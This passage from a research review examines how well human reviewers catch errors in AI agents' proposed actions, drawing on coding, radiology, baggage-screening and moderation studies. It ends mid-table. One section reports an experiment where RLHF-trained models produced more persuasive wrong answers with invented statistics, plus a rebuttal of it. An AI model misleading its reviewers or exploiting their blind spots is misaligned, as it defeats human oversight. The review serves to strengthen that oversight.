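*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how time and skill affect the checking of an agent's work. Thirty-six programmers each received six short Python tasks. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmer decided when it was ready to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a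 charge and an equal refund would have seen a total other than zero. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They recognised another four but failed to repair them. A reviewer at an approval step only has to reject bad code, so the comparable catch rate is about 45%.

Participants fixed 27.8% of defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, so many of them learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. They went beyond the required checks about 91% of the time in both rounds, but they tested something specific to the task in 63% of cases in the second round, up from 50% in the first. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

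Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six programmers were beginners and seven were advanced, so the gap between those groups is roughly 2 defects out of 12 against 8 out of 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although a modest one could easily go undetected in a study of 36 people.

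Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference is weaker evidence for giving reviewers more time than it appears, because finding a defect itself adds time, as finding a polyp did in colonoscopy. The programmer has to get the code changed and run the checks again.

According to the typing records, participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 42% where they didn't. Multiplying these shares by the average times suggests that about four of the five extra minutes passed without typing. Participants may have spent those minutes reading and thinking, which could have led them to the defect, or waiting for the agent to repair it. Researchers could find out which by recording when each person first noticed the defect, or by setting the time limits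 at random.

Time also varied between tasks in a way that had little to do with success.

| What the silent defect did | Defects fixed | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one booking | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
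| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |

Nearly everyone missed the booking defect, despite spending longer on that task than on the billing one. To find it, a programmer had to think of testing two classes where one ends exactly when the next begins. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants produced no evidence that would have revealed the defect. In five they produced it but did not see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but did not fix it.

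Participants who missed an error seldom knew it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found similar overconfidence among 86 Python programmers, who judged short AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones correctly, and were about equally confident in their verdicts on both kinds. If every wrong verdict on a correct statement counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.6, compared with 1.3 for the participants who saw a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

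Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked might be more useful than asking how sure they are. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. They rated the thoroughness of their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught the defect. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make people feel they were thorough.

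A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 50% of the silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 9.1% when a correct task came in between (1 of 11 defects, from only six people). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, although it remained after they adjusted for task difficulty.

These results measure how well people check an agent's work, but not whether they would have checked a person's work better. Every participant used the agent, and the researchers planted the defects. Anthropic's 1,053 testers don't provide that comparison either, because they also saw only an AI's commands.

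### The same mistake under two labels

To isolate the effect of knowing that a machine did the work, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed grading mistakes to 1,339 teachers in Greece, attributing the same mistakes to a colleague in some versions and to an AI grader in others. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Either four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, or only one was, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

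When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a supposed colleague and 1.8 for a supposed AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

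The label therefore had a real but limited effect. The mark was 3 points wrong in every version, and the teachers corrected only about a third to a half of that error, whoever had supposedly made it. Most of their undercorrection had nothing to do with AI. They may have been reluctant to move far from an existing mark, or wanted to give the student some benefit of the doubt.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked teachers about competence only after the teachers had chosen a mark, and on average teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. The extra deference to AI was clearest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

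The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment measured reviewers' willingness to overrule a mistake more than their ability to find one. The label might matter more when a reviewer is unsure of the answer and has to decide whom to believe.

### What people think of AI, and what objecting costs them

A label can also affect people differently depending on their opinion of AI. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

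Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a low opinion of AI caught more of the wrong figures and got more answers right overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. More than half of the figures were wrong, so someone could score better by simply rejecting more of them, without being better at telling right from wrong. At an approval step where 1% of actions are bad, a reviewer who was just as suspicious would mostly hold up good ones. Sceptics might also have found more fault with a person's work, which the experiment did not test.

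Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to object. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the rest also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Having to type seems to have made people less willing to object without making their judgments less accurate. An approval screen that requires a written reason for rejections but not for approvals would probably have a similar effect.

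A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did making the AI's first three answers all correct or all wrong.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They did even worse on a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and 79% of them rejected it. All the figures carried the same AI label, so the differences must come mainly from what a person had to know or do to judge each one.

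### Going along with wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning. In principle, the term covers only the extra errors people make because of the machine, so measuring it requires a comparison with people who get no advice or who get the same advice from a person.

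The best-known experiment in radiology lacks both comparisons. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories, each shown with a suggestion the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

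| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced chose the wrong category more than half of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The three experience groups did equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital with an accurate AI system might see no difference between its best and worst readers until the system failed. This is another reason to test reviewers on seeded errors.

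The fall of 37 to 60 points overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Even when the suggested category was right, the radiologists rejected it about one time in five, so they would probably have made more mistakes than that with no suggestion. For instance, if inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

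A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulges in blood vessels on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans the AI marked a bulge that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called these scans clear in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Following the AI here produced false alarms instead of misses. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, but the results agree with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience helps.

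Wrong advice can also have a much smaller effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast imaging cases when an AI estimated the cancer risk correctly, and for 67.3% when its estimate was wrong. The least experienced trainees lost the most accuracy. A risk estimate may leave more room for a reader's own judgement than a suggested answer does.

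People also defer to other people's judgments. In English breast screening, second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that a colleague wanted to. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore come from seeing any answer before forming one's own. Hiding the AI's answer until reviewers have written down their own would reduce this, but would require doing much of the work twice.

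### Mistakes that read well

The suggestions in these experiments were mostly categories or marks on an image. Current AI models also give reasons, and those reasons can be persuasive even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Because people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the training could teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models from 2023, one to answer questions about a long text and the other to write programs. They then asked people to judge output from before and after the training, without saying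 which was which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. The judges' catch rate fell from 70% to 52% for programs, and from 59% to 35% and 53% to 30% in two versions of the question-answering experiment. It fell even though the judges still used the full three minutes for each answer and spent slightly more time on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

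The judges' comments and the output suggest why. Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, the code was harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they tried. The question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and it sometimes backed them with invented statistics.

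Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments and reported major bugs. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and encouraged the models to exploit flaws in the scoring. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original paper is therefore poor evidence about how often AI companies' training produces misleading models.

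The judges' results are still informative because the bugs concern how the models came to write such answers, not how people judged them. The catch rate fell by 18 to 24 points while the label, the task and the time limit stayed the same, so the wording of an answer or the structure of a program can evidently make a mistake much harder to catch.

But the time limit probably made the wording more important. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read that much, so judges with three minutes had to rely on the model's own argument. Wen and colleagues took the correct answers from people who had no time limit, so a reader with more time could have caught many of the errors. The experiment does not show how many the judges would still have missed with more time.

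Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to check and edit 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

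In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing anything. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company that counts edits as a sign of careful review would therefore overrate some of these doctors' reviews.

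These doctors probably knew the signs of a diabetic emergency, but only five of the 20 acted on them. The reply about a stomach bug was misleading mainly because of what it left out, so someone who read it without thinking again about the child's symptoms would see nothing wrong. A doctor writing from scratch has to decide what is wrong with the child first, though the diagnosis could still be wrong. Biro and colleagues did not compare writing from scratch with checking a draft. They also did not test drafts by a nurse or another doctor, so the 33% may reflect how doctors check drafts in general as much as anything specific to AI.

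### An experiment that would separate the causes

The best-supported cause of low catch rates is that some errors are harder to catch than others. In the programming tasks, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task, although the AI label and the job were the same each time. But these figures don't compare an AI's errors with a person's. If this were the only cause, an AI's mistakes would be harder to catch on average only if a larger share of them were of the difficult kinds than of a person's mistakes. None of these researchers counted how often people and AI systems make each kind.

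Starting from a finished answer probably affects reviewers more than the label alone does. The experiment with teachers suggests that the label matters less, but it was only one experiment, and its answers were easy. The brain scans provide some evidence that starting from a finished answer matters more, as does the earlier experiment in which students who followed a robot found fewer defects in circuit boards than students who worked alone. In both cases, though, the answer came from a machine, so these studies don't separate the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of knowing its source.

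An experiment could separate these causes by having people and AI agents do the same few hundred tasks. A panel of experts with no time limit would look for mistakes in all the work, and reviewers would then check a mixture of it. The researchers would randomly label the work as a person's or an AI's, regardless of who had done it. They would also randomly assign some reviewers to write down what they expected a good answer to contain before seeing the finished work. Together with the true source of the work, this gives eight combinations. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as catches.

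Each comparison could use all of the data, because it would compare one half of the judgements with the other half. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 50% would require about 780 judgements of faulty items, or somewhat more because judgements by the same reviewer tend to be similar. If each reviewer saw four faulty items, 200 to 300 reviewers might be enough. Testing whether the AI label does more harm when an AI really made the mistake would require about four times as many judgements for an effect of the same size.

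The experiment's main weakness would be its expert panel, which would overlook some silent defects. If the panel overlooked more of the AI's defects than the people's, the experiment would make AI errors look easier to catch than they are.

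## What happens when errors are rare and the queue is long

In most experiments on checking an AI's work, people have plenty of mistakes to find. But an agent in ordinary use might propose one bad action in a hundred or a thousand, and the reviewer has to look at all the good ones too.

Extra time and skill help only if the reviewer still uses them on the thousandth item, after hundreds with nothing wrong. A software filter could help by making errors more common among the items the reviewer sees. In the earlier example, the software sent the reviewer 50 of 1,000 actions, including nine-tenths of the errors. If 10 of the 1,000 actions were bad, 9 of the 50 would be bad, so the share of errors the reviewer sees would rise from 1% to 18%.

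A long queue of mostly correct items could lower the catch rate in two ways. Reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare, even at the start of a session, and they may also pay less attention as the hours pass. A break might relieve their tiredness, but it won't change how rare the errors are.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

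*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, one by one to the normal screening work of an American hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising one as out of place. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

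| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists could clearly see many of the cancers they missed in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found the same 7 of those 15 cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other 8.

The test session differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it can't explain why they did better in the test. But people may also try harder when they know they are being scored. The clinic miss rate is imprecise because it comes from one reading of each cancer, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

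*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment that did not show the effect. Even novices missed rare abnormalities no more often than common ones. The task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind. If so, the result would matter little for an approval step where errors are hard to see.

The mammogram results suggest that a person reviewing agents' work will probably catch a larger share of errors in a test full of them than on the job.

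### Seeing less or demanding more evidence

Reviewers who expect few errors could become stricter about what counts as one and dismiss doubtful items they would otherwise have flagged. They could also look less thoroughly. In signal detection theory, the first is a change of criterion, while the second lowers discrimination.

Laboratory studies mostly suggest that rarity shifts people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change how well readers told abnormal images from normal ones, although a later analysis found that it did change their confidence.

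The mammogram figures are harder to explain by strictness alone. If the radiologists had differed in the clinic only by being stricter, and this had lowered their false alarm rate from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers under the bell-curve model, but they missed 30%. Strictness could explain the whole gap if their true false alarm rate in the clinic was about 10%, which is barely possible because the 20% comes from only 50 readings. More likely, they also searched less thoroughly.

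The usual formula for d′ can mislead here. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) had 71 professional airport screeners judge images, of which either 12.5% or 50% contained a threat. By that formula, they discriminated better when threats were rare. Buser considers this implausible and attributes it to the formula's assumption that threats and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. If threats vary more, the formula overstates how well strict reviewers discriminate. After correcting for this, strictness would explain the mammogram results even less well.

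Eye tracking shows that people miss rare targets both by not looking at them and by looking without recognising them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at about 18% of the targets, and they looked straight at another 14% but answered that nothing was there.

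Some misses come from haste. People who repeatedly find nothing get quicker at answering "nothing", and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that they often fixed such mistakes when they could change their response. A short delay during which a user can take back an approval might catch a few of these mistakes, but not errors the user never noticed.

People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and among searches that contained a target, people reported mind wandering more often when targets were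 rare. Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explains much of the prevalence effect, though probably not all of it.

Their statistical method may exaggerate this. Each participant searched at only one level of prevalence, and the models gave each participant a separate baseline. Those baselines could account for much of the difference between the two groups, leaving little for prevalence to explain. Participants also answered the question knowing how the search had felt, so someone who suspected a mistake might have been more willing to admit to daydreaming.

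Whether a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one missed errors. Two people's minds seldom wander on the same items, so a second reviewer should catch many errors that the first missed through inattention. But if both have become less willing to flag errors because errors are rare, both will approve the same doubtful cases. According to Becker and colleagues, one laboratory search study found that double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another found that it did not.

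### Kinds of error that almost never appear

Errors can be fairly common overall while each particular kind is very rare. Mitroff and Biggs studied this with data from a mobile game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

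Mitroff and Biggs drew on millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, and some may have been harder to see. The gap therefore reflects both low expectations and lack of skill. Both would affect someone who approves an agent's actions. A reviewer who has refused several attempts to delete files may be alert to deletions and still miss the first attempt to send raw invoices to an auditor.

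### Attention over a shift

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They noticed fewer of the double jumps after the first half hour. According to Buser, people in later experiments of this kind often started to do worse after 15 to 20 minutes.

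The European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from these experiments, but cites only a conversation with an airport security expert. Mackworth's dial is only loosely comparable to AI review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in such experiments look for signals that quickly vanish, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. An agent's approval request also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention lapses for a moment can look again before clicking "approve", while someone watching the dial would miss a double jump.

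Buser's 71 screeners took two one-hour tests. Some worked without stopping and others took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Neither group became worse at finding threats during the hour, and breaks made no difference to catches or false alarms, but those who worked without breaks reported more distress. Screeners who met few threats did change their criterion, becoming less willing to report a threat over the first 20 minutes or so before settling, even though the researchers had told them how common threats would be. They seem to have learned what to expect from experience in a way that they did not from instructions, which is a reason to doubt that a warning on an approval screen would keep people alert for long.

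In a four-month field study that Buser describes, 22 screeners at a European airport could work for up to an hour at a time. The airport's system added images of fictional threats to some of the bags, and the screeners saw more than 6,000 of them. Their catch rate fell during a session only when they judged many images per minute. However, they could stop whenever they felt tired, and sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results for the later minutes come mostly from people who felt able to go on.

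The largest study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), covered 642,035 planted threats and 1,482 screeners. Catch rates fell slightly as a session went on, even within the 20-minute limit, and fell faster when screeners were busy. At a typical catch rate of 87%, a threat that came one standard deviation later in the session was about 0.3 percentage points less likely to be caught. Catch rates were about one percentage point higher in a quiet room away from the passengers than at the checkpoint.

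Differences between screeners were far larger. Latscha and colleagues' model implies that a screener one standard deviation above average catches about 92% of planted threats, while one who is one standard deviation below average catches about 80%. An airport would gain much more from choosing and training its screeners well than from shortening their sessions by a few minutes.

These declines are much smaller than the one among Anthropic's testers, whose refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5% over a long coding session. Airport screeners have no other task during a session, and they know that their employer tracks their performance. The testers were busy coding, and each request interrupted them. The airport results may therefore be a better guide to a dedicated approval team than to a programmer who approves an agent's commands while working.

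### Moderating posts

Social media companies employ thousands of people to decide whether posts break their rules. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a 2020 report from New York University's Stern School of Business, put the number of Facebook moderators at about 15,000 and their workload at about three million items a day. That is 200 each, or one every 2.4 minutes over an eight-hour day. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. At that volume, this would mean at least 300,000 wrong decisions a day.

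Those figures are out of date, and the error rate combines wrongful removals with missed violations. Moderators also mostly see posts that users or software have already flagged, so violations are much more common in their queue than on the platform as a whole. In that respect, their work is more like approving what a filter passes on than screening every bag.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number and qualifications of their moderators for each official EU language. They must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. Reversals are a poor measure of how much moderators miss. In an invented example, two moderators each review 1,000 flagged posts, 100 of which break the rules. In both cases, half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and all of them win.

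| | Stricter moderator | More lenient moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 60 | 30 |
| Permitted posts removed | 20 | 4 |
| Removals later reversed | 10 of 80 (13%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| Violations missed | 40 | 70 |

The lenient moderator has half the reversal rate and misses far more violations. Someone whose harmful post stays up has no reason to complain. A person who reported the post might, but many harmful posts are never reported. An agent's approval log has the same bias, because the agent's user soon notices when a useful action is blocked but may never learn that a bad one went ahead.

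Many moderation errors are also disagreements about the rule. Two careful people can disagree, for example, about whether a post that quotes a slur to criticise it breaks a ban on slurs or falls under an exception for criticism. Suppose a moderator and an auditor each depart from the intended reading of a yes-or-no rule in 5% of cases, independently. They will disagree in 9.5% of cases, so a company that treats the auditor as always right will report almost twice the moderator's true error rate. A clearer rule might settle such cases, but more time per post would not.

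Rarity can also affect how people apply a rule, in the opposite direction from the prevalence effect. In a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, people who judged proposals for scientific experiments became more likely to call a doubtful one unethical when unethical proposals became rare. To find the reason, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) used a simpler task in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asking people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale, and after that only 10% did.

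Once blue dots became rare, people who were told after each answer whether they were right called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, while people without feedback called more of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice they are raising too many false alarms and hold back, while people without it notice only that they keep answering "no" and start answering "yes" more often.

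Moderators who never hear whether they were right might therefore gradually apply a rule more broadly as violations become rare, although judging coloured dots is very different from judging hate speech. People who approve an agent's actions hear mostly about their needless refusals. Lyu and colleagues did not test such one-sided feedback, but if their explanation is right, it would push reviewers towards approving more.

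### Planting errors on purpose

Many airports make threats appear less rare to keep screeners alert and to measure their performance. Their X-ray systems project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of 1% to 4% of real bags, then immediately show the screener whether they caught or missed each fake threat.

Planted images measure screeners' performance fairly well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed data on about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, where the paper reports an average catch rate of 79.5%.

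A screener's score becomes reasonably reliable after about 100 planted images, when roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is luck. With threats in 2.9% of bags, as at this airport, a screener has to judge about 3,400 bags to see that many. The number of images needed rose from 92 in the first half-year to 205 in the eighth, probably because screeners had learned the pictures and nearly everyone was scoring well. Buser recommends regularly replacing some of the images, perhaps a tenth each year.

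Planted items can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that artefacts from the projection may reveal that an image was planted. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners in that study considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A reviewer who learns to spot planted commands by their odd file names would score well without catching any more real errors.

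Airport records can't easily show whether planting errors makes people better at finding real ones, because real bombs almost never turn up. Becker and colleagues tested this in a laboratory eye-tracking experiment. Students did one block of 150 searches as normal and another with 50 extra searches mixed in, each containing a target that the computer pointed out afterwards. The catch rate on the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not clearly increase.

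The benefit depended on the kind of target. In a larger experiment with 160 students, those who saw only planted Ts became better at finding real Ts but not Os. When a fifth of the planted targets were of one kind, people became slightly better at finding that kind. Eye movements showed that after seeing many planted targets of one kind, people looked first at shapes that resembled it but did not look at more shapes in total, which may explain these results.

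This limits how much planting errors can help people who review agents' work. A company that plants only dangerous deletions may make its reviewers better at catching deletions but leave them just as likely to miss a leaked password. It also can't plant kinds of errors that nobody has thought of.

Becker and colleagues also planted targets at a much higher rate than airports do. In their first experiment, adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary searches raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue of 1,000 agent actions with 10 real errors, a company would have to plant 320 more, and reviewers would spend nearly a quarter of their time on fakes. Planting at an airport's rate takes much less time, but errors would still be rare, and there is only weak evidence that planting so few helps reviewers catch more. When Evans and colleagues inserted enough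 cases to triple the share of cancers in their clinic, the radiologists still missed 30% of the inserted ones.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of simulated screening, found that planting cases did not raise the catch rate above what a second reader achieved.

### Other remedies

Short bursts of frequent targets have a better record than most remedies for the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased catches was interrupting the search with short runs in which targets were common and people got feedback. False alarms also rose, so part of the gain probably came from people being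 more willing to report a target. Becker and colleagues tried the same approach with students and found more catches without more false alarms, but the students raised so few false alarms to begin with that a small increase would be hard to detect.

Becker and colleagues also list several methods that failed. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Splitting each image into two halves, shown one after the other, did not help either. Filming people while they searched improved their overall catch rate but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Motivation may help more, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports improvements both from motivating people and from giving them misleading feedback about their performance. An employer could hardly keep giving misleading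 feedback, because staff would eventually find out.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to point to whatever looked most like a target, instead of asking whether one was present. People then found rare targets as reliably as common ones, but they had to pick something in every image, including the great majority with no target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was really a target, the same people began to miss rare targets again.

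The approach might still suit an agent's queue if someone else answers the second question. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious action from each batch of 20, which would send 50 of 1,000 actions to a specialist. If 10 of the 1,000 are bad and the reviewer always picks a bad action when the batch contains one, about 9 of the specialist's 50 would be bad. That is a prevalence of 18%, the same as with the software filter in the earlier example. Actions would have to wait until their batch was complete, so this wouldn't work for an agent that needs an answer within seconds.

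### How far an approval queue resembles an X-ray queue

An approval queue has the features that seem to cause the prevalence effect: errors are rare, the answer is nearly always the same, and reviewers seldom learn what they missed. Very rare kinds of error are probably a worse problem in an approval queue than in baggage screening, because a general-purpose agent can make more kinds of error than there are kinds of prohibited items.

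The main difference is that most of the experiments asked people to find an object whose appearance they knew, while an approver has to read a request and compare it with what the user wanted. Many bad actions contain nothing that looks bad. For such errors, as in the invoice case, expecting few errors may matter less than missing information.

Errors also become rarer as agents improve. Suppose a new version of an agent makes 2 errors per 1,000 actions instead of 10, and its reviewers' catch rate drops from 70% to 50% because they see so few errors. They would catch one error per 1,000 actions instead of seven, for the same amount of reading. Fewer errors would get through, one instead of three, but a company that still relied on the old catch rate would overestimate how many errors its reviewers were catching.

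## Whether better evidence can replace time and skill

In the invoice case, an accountant could study the request to send report.csv for an hour without finding the mistake, because the request does not show that the file contains raw invoice rows. A second accountant reading the same request would probably approve it too. Both need to know what is in the file, and they cannot learn that from the request, however much time or skill they have.

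How often this happens matters to all four views. If missing facts cause many of the misses, a company should improve its approval screen before paying for longer reviews, experts or second readers. Software that checks the work before a person does needs the same facts, although it can read a long record of an agent's steps more cheaply. If reviewers usually have the facts but overlook or misjudge them, a better screen will help less. On the time curve, adding a missing fact raises the ceiling, while arranging the same facts more clearly should mainly help people reach it sooner.

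### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues compared four screens. Their 80 participants, 20 per screen, made 960 decisions in all. The plain prompt briefly described the action. A fuller prompt added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log also showed the user's original instructions and all the agent's actions in order. The organised screen contained the same facts as the log but grouped the important ones. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The participant still had to judge whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

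| Screen | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
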